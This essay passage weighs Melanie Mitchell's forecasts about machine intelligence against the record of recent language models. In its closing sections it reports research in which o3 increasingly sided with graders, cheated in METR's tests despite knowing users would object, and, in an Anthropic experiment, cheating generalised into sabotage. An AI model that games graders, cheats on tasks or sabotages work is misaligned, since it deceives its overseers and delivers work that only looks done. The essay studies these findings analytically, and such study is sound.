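Mitchell made predictions that people can now check. In her book, she called it "extremely unlikely" that machines could match people at translation and reading comprehension "exclusively from online data, with essentially no real understanding". In her 2018 article, she wrote that progress would probably require a step back from "ever bigger networks". She told Harris that scaling up GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would not produce general intelligence. Her paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) attributes overconfident forecasts to four fallacies. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she explained that one of them is the belief that intelligence goes on entirely inside the brain, when it also depends on a body and its surroundings.

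Bigger networks have since gone much further than Mitchell expected. Language models now translate fluently, including sentences about pigs in pens. They also answer questions about long documents and do parts of AI companies' own research, all without having had a body or a childhood. They got most of their general knowledge from text, though developers also train them with rewards.

Mitchell could say that these models still have no real understanding, but then a machine can do a great deal without it, which casts doubt on her first premise. She could instead grant that they understand much of what they read, but then a machine can understand without growing up as a child does.

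A third answer fits Mitchell's objection better. Human writing records human culture, so training a model on it is an odd kind of upbringing. Language models became general by absorbing what people had written, not by reasoning from a few facts as a purely logical machine might. They picked up some human values along with the knowledge. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o about giving everyone tumours to cure cancer, it sensibly refused.

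AI systems also acquired human prejudices. In 2021 Mitchell listed racial and gender bias among the immediate problems with AI. This fits her expectation that an intelligent machine would share human faults, but it does not show that intelligence requires them. A model can learn a prejudice from text for the same reason that it learns spelling. If developers can train the prejudice away without reducing the model's abilities, then intelligence does not depend on it.

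Some alignment researchers now accept part of Mitchell's point. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* says that language models learn a great deal by imitating people, so it is unsurprising that they show behaviour typical of the human drive for approval. It connects the belief that alignment is hard with the belief that future AI will lack that drive.

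*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) defends the gloomier prediction while acknowledging that ruthlessness is "a very specific and strange thing" to expect of a mind. It proposes debating future algorithms rather than the true nature of intelligence. Future algorithms are a better subject than the one Mitchell and Russell chose, because machines that learn by imitating people may turn out differently from machines that learn mainly from rewards.

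### Adding fast

Hofstadter's guess has held up well. A language model runs on chips that do trillions of calculations a second, but it cannot use them directly to do a sum. It has to work out the answer in its own network, often by writing out the steps as a person would on paper. Harris mentioned that GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers but failed with longer ones.

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers on paper takes 100 single-digit multiplications, not counting the additions. If a model gets each one right 99% of the time, the chance that it gets all of them right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%.

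A model with a tool that runs programs can write one line of code and get the exact answer from the hardware almost immediately. It uses the tool only when it needs a calculation, so it is not overwhelmed in the way Hofstadter feared. People also have calculators, but they cannot write and run a program in under a second.

Hofstadter was broadly right about thinking machines without tools, but Mitchell was wrong to infer that a thinking machine would lose a computer's speed and precision. In 2019 she made fun of the idea of a machine that could talk like a person and keep "unfettered access to all of its mechanical capabilities". An AI agent with access to a computer is fairly close to such a machine.

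### Goals that training produces

Experiments on models trained with rewards test Mitchell's central claim more directly. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided with the grader more often. This goal developed as training went on, without anyone inserting it, much as Mitchell said a machine's goals would. Russell's account of people writing an objective and putting it into a machine does not fit this case well.

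But Mitchell also predicted that common sense and social judgement would temper the machine's pursuit of its goals. In METR's tests, o3 cheated even though it could often describe cheating as something its users would not want.

The Anthropic experiment in which cheating spread to sabotage is even closer to her view of intelligence as an integrated whole. The model's traits were connected, and the connection seems to have depended on how the model interpreted the cheating, because permission to cheat weakened the spread. A machine with a single goal stored in one place would not behave that way. Mitchell expected the connections between traits to keep a machine decent, but here they spread bad behavior.

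Mitchell could fairly object that these versions of o3 had no safety training, and that none of the models is generally intelligent in her sense or has lived in human society. But if people decide that a machine is not truly intelligent whenever it behaves badly, no experiment could count against her claim. The claim would also give no assurance of safety from a very capable machine that falls short of her definition.
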